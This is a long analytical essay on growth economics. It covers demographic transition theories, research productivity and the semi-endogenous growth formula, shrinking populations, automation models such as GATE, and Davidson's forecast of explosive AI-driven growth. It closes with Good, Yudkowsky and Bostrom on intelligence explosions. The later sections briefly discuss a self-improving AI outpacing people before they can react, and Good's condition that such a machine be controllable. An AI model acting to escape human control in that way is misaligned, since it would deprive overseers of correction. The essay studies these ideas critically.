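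Economists have proposed other causes for the fall in births, and Galor (2012) compares the evidence for several of them. Rising income is a weak explanation, since fertility in England and Germany peaked within four years of each other although England was much richer. Falling mortality came too early to be a sufficient cause, because English life expectancy had been rising for more than a century before births declined. It may still have contributed, since a longer working life makes education more valuable. Better wages for women also meant that time spent on children cost more in lost earnings. None of the economic explanations fits France easily, because its fertility began to fall in the mid-eighteenth century, well before it industrialised. Galor accepts that the cause there was probably cultural.

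A further criticism is that the theory is too flexible. Galor and Weil specify only the general shape of the equations for technology and skill, so simulations need particular functions and parameter values, which researchers often choose to match the history they want to explain. Such simulations show that the mechanism could have produced the three regimes, but not that it did. Galor answers mainly with tests of the separate mechanisms. He also cites a study of 21 developed economies between 1820 and 2015 that found the fall in fertility important for later growth. This is a reasonable answer, but testing the mechanisms separately does not establish how much each contributed to the overall result.

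Some historians and economists attribute the take-off to other causes, such as property rights, coal or a new culture of science. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, emphasises the closer link between theoretical knowledge and its practical use. In his review *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, Galor (2026) discusses this work as part of the longer process of development. He treats institutions, culture and geography as influences on the speed of the loops, so societies that protected property and spread knowledge made the transition earlier. Galor and Weil similarly suggest that emigration and grain from the Americas eased Europe's shortage of land at a crucial time.

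This reply is partly convincing, because neither coal nor secure property rights explain why richer parents began to have fewer children. Without that change, a larger population could have absorbed much of the gain. But to explain why Britain industrialised before China, Galor has to appeal to the factors that rival theories treat as most important.

Galor's review also considers what happens if fertility is permanently below replacement, which the theory allows. He expects a shrinking population to bring more resources per person, more education per child and more women into paid work. He also expects it to encourage the adoption of AI, which he thinks could speed up innovation even as the number of people falls. He gives no equation or data for this last expectation. In the original model, a falling population slows technological progress, and slower progress makes education less worthwhile,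 so schooling also declines. Galor's optimism therefore requires AI to replace L in the equation for technology.

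## Why modern growth still depends on the number of researchers

The leading growth models of the early 1990s, by Paul Romer and others, tied technology to the number of people even more simply than Galor and Weil did:

(dA/dt)/A = cE

This is Kremer's equation for invention, with research effort, E, in place of the whole population. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doubles technology's growth rate. Economists call this link between an economy's size and its growth rate a scale effect.

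Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that growth in industrial countries contradicted Romer's equation. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) in the United States had risen more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but growth had not increased. Under the equation, five times as many researchers would have raised growth from 2% a year to 10%.

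### The semi-endogenous formula

Jones kept the assumption that researchers produce growth, but he let ideas get harder to find. In his version, the ideas production function, the growth rate of technology is

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of technology. In the long run, therefore,

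growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort

The growth rate of technology moves towards this value. If technology grows faster than this, A^β rises faster than E^λ and growth slows, and if it grows more slowly, the opposite happens and growth speeds up.

With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology grows about 1.3% a year when research effort grows 4% a year, and about 0.3% when research effort grows 1%. Output per person grows faster than technology because people also invest in more machines. In a Cobb-Douglas economy where capital's exponent is one third, it grows 1.5 times as fast as technology, or about 1.9% and 0.5% a year in the two cases.

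A one-time increase in research has no permanent effect on the growth rate. If the number of researchers doubles once, technology at first grows twice as fast, but the extra growth fades as the easier ideas run out. Eventually, technology is 25% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. Higher saving and research subsidies can therefore make a country richer without changing its long-run growth rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a model that adds saving and investment.

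Technology growth adjusts slowly to changes in the growth of research effort. Suppose research effort has grown at 4% a year for a long time and its growth suddenly drops to 1%. With the same λ and β, technology growth falls from 1.3% to 0.6% after 50 years and 0.4% after 100. Growth today can therefore still reflect faster research growth that ended decades ago.

### Research productivity since the 1930s

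Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb tested Romer's assumption directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in final form in 2020. They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If Romer's equation is right, this ratio is constant. Because the definition counts an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, they concede that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

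For the whole US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity by dividing the growth of total factor productivity by research effort, which is research spending adjusted for wages. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, mostly because of that rise. The fall was interrupted in the 1990s, when growth in total factor productivity recovered by more than research effort rose.

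They repeated the calculation in fields where they could measure progress more directly.

| Field | Measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Total factor productivity | 5.1% | 14 |
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 10 |
| Crops | Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | About 5% | 14 |
| Medicine | Lower mortality from cancer and heart disease | About 5% | 14 |

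The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the time Bloom and colleagues studied it, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also examined individual firms, where the data are worse but cover more of the economy. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms in their sample, by about 10% a year on average.

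When λ is 1, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of technology, so these declines depend on how fast technology is growing as well as on β. For chips, dividing the 6.8% decline by growth of 35% a year gives a β of about 0.2. Models of AI research also use separate values of β for software and hardware. The economy-wide estimate of 3.1 is much higher because a similar decline accompanied technology growth of only about 1.6% a year. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, rounds this estimate to 3 and gives a β of about 2 if λ is three quarters. The choice makes little difference to the formula's result. If research effort grows at 4% a year, technology grows at 1.3% a year when λ is 1 and 1.5% when λ is three quarters.

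### What the research figures leave out

Research effort is hard to measure. The series for the whole economy includes spending on software, books, music and films, and it covers only the United States, although American firms also use foreign ideas. Firms may also formally record more of their research than they used to. If a factory in the 1930s improved its machines on the shop floor and its successor has an R&D department, the figures overstate the growth of research. But the overstatement would have to be enormous for Romer's equation to hold. If effort had grown only half as fast as the series implies, β would still be about 1.8.

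Total factor productivity is also an imperfect measure of new ideas. It rises when workers and capital move from badly run firms to better ones, even if nobody invents anything. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Productivity growth would then slow because good inventions spread less easily, even if researchers found them as quickly as before. This explanation fits the economy-wide figures better than the figures for chips and crops, which measure improvements in the product itself.

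*Something Is Getting Harder to Find But It's Not Ideas* objects more generally that rising research effort and flat growth do not by themselves show that ideas are running out. A research system that became more wasteful every decade would produce the same figures. But there is some direct evidence that research also gets harder as knowledge accumulates. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors now obtain their first patent at an older age and work in larger teams, as one would expect if they had more to learn before reaching the frontier. Nobody has separated the two causes well enough to say how much of the estimated β would disappear if research were better organised. To the extent that waste is the cause, growth could continue with fewer additional researchers than the formula implies.

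### Fully endogenous growth

The number of researchers has multiplied, but in a rival group of theories, growth does not have to depend on this increase. In Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* and related models of the late 1990s, a larger economy has more kinds of products. If the number of products doubles along with the number of researchers, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Total research rises while growth stays constant, which is the pattern Jones observed.

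Economists call this fully endogenous growth, because choices about research can permanently change the growth rate. If this theory is correct, a constant population could sustain exponential growth in living standards, so economic growth would not depend on population growth even without automation.

The theory implies that research productivity should be constant within each product line, but the figures for chips and crops show that it fell steeply. Perhaps those lines are unusual, and most growth comes from inventing new ones, as electric power followed steam. If all growth came from new product lines, the economy-wide figures would be the right test, and they show the 41-fold decline. It is harder to rule out that growth comes from a mixture of new and existing lines. Some tests have also found that fully endogenous models forecast productivity growth better than semi-endogenous ones,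 although they fit past growth only slightly better.

Even so, the semi-endogenous theory has the stronger case. The rival theory works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to research effort. If products multiply more slowly, the scale effect returns, and if they multiply faster, research per product falls and growth fades. Models of product variety give no reason to expect exact proportionality except under a special choice of parameters.

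### Temporary and lasting sources of growth

Research effort can grow because a larger share of people do research, because researchers become more skilled, or because the population grows. Jones (2002) documented the first two changes in the United States. The share of American workers who were scientists and engineers in R&D rose from about 0.25% in 1950 to more than 0.75% in 1993. The share of adults who had finished high school rose from less than 25% in 1940 to more than 80% in 1993, and the share who had completed four years of college rose from about 5% to more than 20%.

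Tripling the share of workers in research over 43 years added about 2.6 percentage points a year to the growth of research effort. If the share kept rising at that pace, it would eventually contribute 0.8 points a year to technology growth (with λ = 1 and β = 3.1), but every American worker would be a researcher by the 2180s. Schooling has a similar limit, because people who study longer have fewer years left to work.

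New researchers in China and India add to growth in the same temporary way. Ideas cross borders, so living standards depend on the total population of the countries producing new ideas. Jones thinks these countries may eventually include the whole world. As more countries join, research effort can grow faster than world population, but only until everyone with the ability and opportunity to do research is included.

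These reserves are large. If the number of researchers rose tenfold, technology would eventually be about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Spread over a century, that would add about 0.7% a year to technology growth. After that, the number of researchers could grow only as fast as the population. World population is growing by 0.83% in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). Even if that rate lasted indefinitely, it would support technology growth of less than 0.3% a year.

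### A shrinking population

Most growth models assume that the population is constant or growing. In a 2022 article, Jones examines what happens if it falls. Each generation then has fewer researchers, while ideas keep getting harder to find. New ideas arrive more and more slowly, and because their total effect is finite, technology and income per person approach a ceiling while the population shrinks towards zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, after a book on falling birth rates by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

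He calculates how far income per person can rise in an economy where productivity initially grows by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year. It ends up only 60% to 90% above its starting level, depending on λ and β. In Romer's version, where ideas do not get harder to find, growth still stops, but income per person ends up 170% above its starting level.

The next table applies Jones's equations, with λ = 1 and β = 3, to a growing, a constant and a shrinking population. In all three cases, income per person starts at 1 and is initially growing by 1% a year.

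| Population growth per year | Income per person after 100 years | After 200 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.83 | 2.72 | Grows by 0.33% a year |
| 0% | 1.59 | 1.91 | Keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
| −1% | 1.42 | 1.53 | Never exceeds 1.59 |

People in a shrinking population are at first only slightly poorer than people in a constant one. After a century the shrinking population has 37% as many people, but each is just 10% poorer. Over longer periods the gap in income grows without limit, because only the constant population keeps adding ideas at a useful rate.

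A smaller population would also have more machines and buildings per person, and some models find that this alone can keep income growing. Jones replies that equipment wears out by perhaps 3% to 5% a year, much faster than populations shrink, so the gain is temporary. A more serious uncertainty is whether fertility will stay low. Groups with many children could become a larger share of the population, as ultra-Orthodox Jews have in Israel, or governments could find ways to raise birth rates. In Jones's model with fertility as a choice, even a policy that is best for everyone from then on may not restore growth if the population has already shrunk for long enough.

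How soon this could matter depends on when the world's population peaks. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. It estimates an 80% probability that the population will peak this century, up from an estimate of about 30% a decade earlier.

The peak may come sooner. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) project a peak of around 9 billion people in about 2056, as Qazinform reports in *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They calculate that women worldwide now have at most 2.19 children on average, just below the 2.20 needed to keep the population stable. The UN's figure for 2026 is 2.23. They acknowledge that a gap this small is within the margin of error, but the UN has repeatedly lowered its population projections.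 Its 2015 edition projected 11.2 billion people in 2100, a billion more than the current one. Fertility has fallen fast even in countries that are not rich, to 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand in 2025.

These projections imply that population growth, the only lasting source of economic growth in the semi-endogenous formula, could end within this century. Economic growth need not stop when the population peaks, because the share of people doing research can still rise for decades.

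For automation to replace population growth, machines would have to supply research effort that keeps growing. If machines made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped improving, technology would eventually be about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but its long-run growth rate would still depend on population growth. With a constant population and β = 3.1, the combined research effort of people and machines would have to grow by 4% a year to sustain technology growth of 1.3% a year.

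## What happens when machines replace labour in production

Machines could make a constant population steadily richer even if people still did all the research. Reinvesting output gives a society more machines but not more people, so the more of the work machines can do, the less a fixed number of workers limits output.

### Labour's share and the growth rate

In the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = A K^α L^(1−α), labour's exponent, 1−α, equals the share of income that workers receive in a competitive economy. Suppose the number of workers is constant and people invest a constant share of output in capital. Output and capital then come to grow at the same rate, g. Technology contributes its own growth rate, g_A, and capital contributes α times g:

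g = g_A + αg

Solving for g gives

g = g_A / (1−α)

If the population grows, the same formula gives the growth of output per person.

A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% directly. The extra output pays for 1% more capital, which raises output by a further α%, and so on. These rounds add up to 1.7% if labour's share is 60% (α = 0.4) and 5% if it is 20% (α = 0.8). So if technology grows by 1% a year, cutting labour's share from 60% to 20% raises output growth from 1.7% to 5% a year.

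The full increase would take generations, because people have to build the additional capital. If they save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth rises to 2.3% as soon as labour's share falls, to 3.8% after 50 years and to 4.5% after a century.

With a smaller labour share, a given rate of technology growth raises output per person faster, but technology still has to keep growing. In the semi-endogenous formula with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology grows by 0.3% a year when research effort grows by 1% a year. Output per person then grows by 0.5% a year with a labour share of 60% and by 1.6% with a share of 20%. If research effort stops growing, both rates decline towards zero. Partial automation of this kind makes people richer, but their incomes still depend in the long run on the number of researchers.

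### When machines can do all the work

If machines can do everything that workers do, labour's exponent falls to zero and output is proportional to capital:

Y = AK

A is now the yearly output of one unit of capital. People add sY to the capital stock each year, where s is the saving rate, and a fraction δ of it wears out. Dividing the net addition by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − δ

With 25% saving, an A of one third and 5% depreciation, growth is 3.3% a year. This continues with a constant population and no new technology, so the basic decoupling claim holds. But 3.3% is close to the recent growth rate of the world economy. To reach 30% a year at the same saving rate, A would have to be 1.4, which means that machines would produce goods worth their own cost in less than nine months. If A stayed at one third, growth would reach only 28% even if people invested their whole output.

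Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, reach a stronger conclusion. They find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research. In their simplest case, machines and workers are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

B is the productivity of a worker. As capital accumulates, AK comes to dominate the sum, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, and they exclude economies where A is very low. In the example above, an A of one third is low enough to keep growth at today's rate. Their conclusion therefore requires machines that reproduce themselves much faster than today's capital does. Today's capital includes houses, roads and equipment that needs an operator,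 so its output is a poor estimate of A in an automated economy, but no better one exists.

If the machines also improve, the growth rate rises. The table uses the same saving and depreciation rates and a constant population, with A starting at one third.

| Improvement in machines | Growth at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| A constant number of human researchers (β = 3.1, improvement of 1% a year at first) | 4.3% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
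| 1% a year | 4.3% | 9.7% | 18.7% |

If A rose by 5% a year, growth would pass 30% after about 26 years. The row with a constant number of researchers matters most for the decoupling claim. Before automation, those researchers would have produced ever slower growth. With full automation, each improvement permanently raises how fast machines multiply, so growth keeps accelerating even as ideas get harder to find.

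When A rises at a constant rate, growth is super-exponential but not hyperbolic. Trammell and Korinek also consider whether people would save less as they became rich, which could stop the acceleration. They find that growth would keep accelerating unless people became ever less willing to postpone consumption in return for higher interest.

### Imperfect substitutes, land and the cost of robots

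Machines can sustain growth without being perfect substitutes for workers. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, output per unit of capital falls as machines accumulate, but never below a certain level. Growth can continue as long as saving at that level exceeds depreciation. Estimates for today's economy put the elasticity at 1 or below, so AI would have to change how production works rather than just add more of the same kinds of machines.

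Land and other natural resources cannot multiply either. Trammell and Korinek include them in a Cobb-Douglas function and obtain the same formula as for labour, with the resource share in place of labour's share. If resources receive 5% of income, output eventually grows 20 times as fast as technology, compared with 1.5 times in an economy where labour receives two thirds. They count this as a more than tenfold increase. But an economy that started with A at one third would take a long time to reach that rate. With technology growing by 1% a year, output would grow by 4% at first, 8% after 50 years and 11% after a century. Because the formula multiplies the growth of technology, even a small resource share makes growth depend on research again.

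The switch to machines might not require a breakthrough in AI. Trammell and Korinek suppose that a robot able to do a person's work has a fixed cost. Firms do better to buy ordinary equipment while labour is cheap, but robots eventually become profitable as capital accumulates and wages rise. If capital's exponent is one third, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot, which is $500,000 for a $1 million robot. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point, whether or not current data show signs of it. This conclusion depends on wages continuing to rise until then. If the population shrinks, the ceiling on income per person in Charles Jones's model could be too low to make robots profitable.

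Full automation could raise or lower wages. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, a worker's wage depends only on B, so adding machines does not change it. If people remain better than machines at some things, wages can rise rapidly, because machines become plentiful while human work stays scarce. Wages can also fall if owners of capital buy robots instead of equipment for human workers. Average output per person rises in all three cases, even when most people who live on wages become poorer.

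### Automating one task at a time

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, divides production into many tasks, whereas a single exponent for labour implies that machines replace workers equally well in every task. Machines can do some of the tasks and people have to do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so more of one is of limited use without more of the others.

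If machines can do a fraction f of the tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, the production function takes a simple form (apart from a constant for technology):

1/Y = f²/K + (1−f)²/L

When capital becomes very plentiful, the first term on the right disappears, and output approaches L/(1−f)². With half of all tasks automated, this limit is four times what workers could produce by doing everything themselves. It rises to 100 times that amount with 90% of tasks automated and 10,000 times with 99%, and only full automation removes it.

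Automating a fixed set of tasks therefore raises growth only until output reaches the new limit. Sustained growth requires continued automation. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, the limit rises by about 2% a year, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Output per person can then grow even if population and technology stay constant. The model can thus account for a century of automation that did not raise the growth rate. Sustaining growth of 30% a year would require automating about 12% of the remaining tasks every year, and people would also have to build machines fast enough to do those tasks.

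Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, relies on this model more than on models with a single elasticity, but lists several weaknesses. The model does not explain what determines the speed of automation. In the model, workers move immediately from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and a newly invented task can only lower output. Firms may also find ways to do without a task that resists automation, which would remove the limit it imposes.

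### Epoch AI's GATE simulation

The research organisation Epoch AI built a simulation, GATE, in which the economy determines the speed of automation. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), combines the task model with assumptions about AI development. The main input is computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Using more of it for training lets AI systems do more kinds of tasks, and using more of it to run them provides more "digital workers". In his review of the model, the economist Ben Golub describes these digital workers as turning labour into an input that can be accumulated.

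Every year in GATE, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, computer chips, and research on chips and software. The planner chooses what is best for a typical household over the long run and, in the default version, knows exactly how AI will develop. Capital's exponent is 0.35, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. World output starts at $110 trillion, with $450 trillion of capital and 3.6 billion workers, and the workforce grows by 0.25% a year. General technology stays constant because machines in the model do no research outside AI.

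By these figures, output is about a quarter of the value of capital. GATE also assumes 6.5% depreciation, so with 25% saving, the formula g = sA − δ would give slightly negative growth. The simulation's fast growth must therefore come from digital workers that are cheaper than ordinary capital for the work they do and become cheaper as chips and software improve.

The announcement of the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), reports growth of between 2 and 20 times the recent average of 3% while automation is under way. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year at between 50% and 70% of tasks. They then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors do not know whether full automation is possible, and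 workers whose tasks disappear cannot move to others. Growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho were surprised that complementary tasks held growth back so little. The task model helps to explain why. With GATE's elasticity, automating 30% of tasks can multiply effective labour by up to 2.5, and output by up to 1.8 without any additional ordinary capital. Output growing at 20% a year would reach that limit in little more than three years. Growth stays high in the simulation because the planner invests enormous amounts, which allows AI to take over further tasks quickly.

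These amounts are the least believable part of the simulation. Potlogea and Ho report that the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for the Stargate data centres of OpenAI and its partners. Allowing for uncertainty and weaker incentives for research reduces initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than investors have spent. The default settings also give growth of 23% for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They suggest that the world may be investing too little in AI, but admit that investors may know something that the model leaves out.

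Correcting GATE's known omissions would move its results in both directions. Its digital workers can do physical tasks without robots, which makes automation look too easy, but its general technology never improves. Letting that technology respond to output would often make growth hyperbolic, according to the technical paper, but this was difficult to combine with a planner who looks far ahead. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions. In the simulation, growth can accelerate well before full automation, but this doesn't establish how soon AI will automate the tasks.

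### AI and the historical loop

Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), connected these models with the long history of growth. In his account, growth stopped accelerating after about 1880 because the demographic transition broke the feedback loop between population and ideas. AI systems that could replace workers would restore the loop, because people could use the additional output to build more such systems. He therefore expected growth to accelerate as it had before the transition.

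He considered whether growth had stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find. In several of the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if the population had kept rising with output, even with research getting harder as fast as it actually did. In the same models, growth stops accelerating after the demographic transition even if research gets harder much more slowly.

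The premodern figures give limited support to the comparison with history, since they fit a single slow transition about as well as continuous feedback. Davidson's case does not depend on them, however, because models designed for modern growth also accelerate when capital replaces labour. A more serious problem is that AI that worked only in production would restore only part of the feedback. People had produced both goods and ideas, so machines would also have to do research to replace them fully.

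Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. He saw a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time, and a chance of more than one third that growth would then exceed 30% a year. Elsewhere in the report he gave a more specific overall estimate of about 30%. The forecasts of human-level AI that he cited, all made before ChatGPT's release, ranged from 15% to 70% by 2080, so the first of his two probabilities was very uncertain.

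Davidson also adjusted Roodman's extrapolation, which gave a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. He started from recent growth of 3.5% instead of the 7% that Roodman's equation implies, which delayed the median date by about 40 years, to the early 2080s. By contrast, in the survey of long-run growth that he examined, all the experts thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. They were shown growth figures only for the twentieth century and were not asked about advanced AI.

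### The exchange with Benjamin Jones

Benjamin Jones, who helped develop the task model, reviewed Davidson's report and judged growth of 30% a year very unlikely. Davidson had pointed out that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, would have a precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends on the starting point. If growth was originally 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning 300% a year would be plausible. He thought the only reliable conclusion from history was that growth had risen by about 3 percentage points.

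Davidson accepted that this weakened his argument. He replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same objection to rule out 3% growth, and would have been wrong. His reply shows that an unprecedented growth rate is possible, but gives no reason to expect one.

Jones also asked what people would buy. He calculated that at 30% a year, incomes would rise about a thousandfold in 25 years. Self-driving cars would save drivers' work, but more cars would not get anyone to their destination faster and might cause traffic jams. Much faster travel would require new inventions and new infrastructure, and the owners of the old infrastructure would resist. Davidson answered that much of the growth could come from products that already exist. Raising everyone's consumption to $1 million a year would multiply average world income by 100, which takes about 18 years at 30% a year. Jones replied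 that poor countries already fail to adopt existing technology because of corruption, conflict and insecure property rights, and that AI does not obviously solve these problems.

Jones and Davidson disagreed most concretely about what would happen if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, calculated that output would quadruple. Under the same formula, output would double with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by Jones's 50% with an elasticity of about 0.37. With GATE's default elasticity, it would nearly triple. These results assume that workers stay in their current tasks. If those in the automated half moved to the other tasks, output would double again, so it would triple even with Jones's elasticity.

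Even a fourfold rise would support growth of 30% a year for only about five years. Davidson agreed that the remaining tasks would eventually slow growth, unless AI could move on to improve other things people value, such as physical work or medical research. Jones found a limited period of very fast growth, such as a decade, more plausible than indefinite growth at 30%.

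## Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom on machines that do research

Davidson and the builders of GATE asked what would happen if machines took over work throughout the economy. An older argument starts with machines taking over only the design of machines. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

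### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

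The first step is reasonable. If people can design a machine, a better designer should be able to improve on their design. But Good compares the machine with the cleverest single person, and thousands of engineers might have contributed to its design. A machine could be a better designer than any one of them and still not match all of them together. People could probably close this gap by running many copies of the machine.

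The step from better machines to an explosion is weaker, because it depends on how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine can then design a better one, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time between one machine and the next shrinks towards zero.

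### The return on reinvested intelligence

An AI could use its intelligence to obtain more computing power or improve its own algorithms, and the improved AI could then do more of the same work. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, treats the size of the return on this reinvestment as a question for economics.

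He illustrates the question with the first nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- If k is well below 1, self-improvement soon stops. For example, the gain might be only the logarithm of the work invested. An investment of 1,000 units then brings a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises it to just 6.915.
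- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, and no single system matters much.
- If k is far above 1 and reinvestment is quick, one system could become vastly more intelligent than people before they had time to react.

How fast a nuclear chain reaction grows depends on k and on how long the neutrons take to arrive. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006 and some neutrons arrived late, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Similarly, an AI that had to wait for new chip factories would improve much more slowly than one that could rewrite its software or rent existing computers. Yudkowsky expects the faster kind of reinvestment.

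With a constant k and a constant delay, growth is exponential, but it can still be slow. The blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner does not experience a "wealth explosion".

### Chip designers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky observes that computing speed doubled about every 18 months while human researchers designed the chips. In a thought experiment, he replaces them with programs that run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on. Under these assumptions, speed reaches infinity after 36 months.

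The same reasoning gives a hyperbola. Let x be the time that the researchers themselves experience, and choose units so that chip speed is S = e^x. For human researchers, x passes at the same rate as calendar time, and S grows exponentially. For researchers who run on the chips, x passes at the rate S:

dx/dt = e^x

The solution is S = 1/(c − t), where c is the date of the singularity. The exponent B for chip speed is 1, as it is for population in Kremer's simple model, with faster chips taking the place of additional people.

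The 36-month figure assumes that a constant number of researchers could have kept up the historical pace, but the number needed rose steeply. Bloom and colleagues' chip figures imply a β of about 0.2. With that value and λ = 1, each doubling of speed raises the growth rate by 74% instead of 100%, and the singularity comes after about 42 months. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would therefore not be enough to prevent the acceleration, although faster thinking would not by itself speed up the construction of chip factories. Yudkowsky does not defend the exact figure, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware.

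Yudkowsky uses the example mainly to show why growth rates from a period of human research can mislead. Moore's law relates the number of transistors to the date, but engineers make the improvements, so faster engineers should produce a faster trend. Even a trend that has been regular for decades can break when its causes change, and Yudkowsky compares this with the Lucas critique in economics. In the 1970s, Robert Lucas pointed out that the old relationship between inflation and unemployment had shifted when the US central bank changed its policy, because people changed their expectations.

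Yudkowsky's extreme case is a mind that runs a million times as fast as a human one and does a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if such minds still took 18 months to design the next generation of chips. This is a good reason not to extrapolate the old trend, but it does not establish the new growth rate. The ideas production function partly answers this criticism of extrapolation, because it separates research effort from the difficulty of finding ideas. However, its β is still estimated from human research and might be different for machines.

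### Evidence from the evolution of the brain

Much of Yudkowsky's evidence for large returns comes from human evolution. By his figures, natural selection took 3.2 million years to get from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million years to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, the second step should have taken much longer than the first.

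The brain's size is further evidence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses such as the immune system. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how the brain worked made extra brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, cheaper lighting can lead people to buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

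Progress might have stayed steady only because competition among early humans rewarded intelligence more and more. Yudkowsky thinks this competition probably did intensify, but argues it could not have made up for tiny gains. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and takes about 768 generations to do so. Mutations with much smaller benefits would usually have disappeared.

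Brains produced by natural selection did not design better brains, but an AI could use each improvement to look for the next. Yudkowsky argues that if roughly constant outside pressure led to steady progress in evolution, an AI driven by its own growing intelligence should progress faster and faster.

This evidence counts against steeply diminishing returns, but it is hard to turn into a value for k or β. Intelligence cannot be measured directly from fossils, so Yudkowsky bases his judgement that progress was steady on brain sizes, tools and other indirect signs. Natural selection also favours abilities that help people reproduce, including by winning allies or mates, and these may not be useful for designing AI. Yudkowsky accepts that the evidence would be weaker if people had chosen mates who seemed even slightly cleverer than others.

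The fossil record also stops at human intelligence. Yudkowsky sees no reason why improvement should become harder at that point, and he cites psychological research on errors in human reasoning as a sign that much room for improvement remains. But research productivity has fallen steeply in the fields that Bloom and colleagues measured. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar pattern in science, and suspected that it was due more to how people organise research than to the difficulty of ideas. If he is right, machines might avoid much of the decline.

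### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, puts the question in a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People provide most of the effort at first, until a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the system provides most of it.

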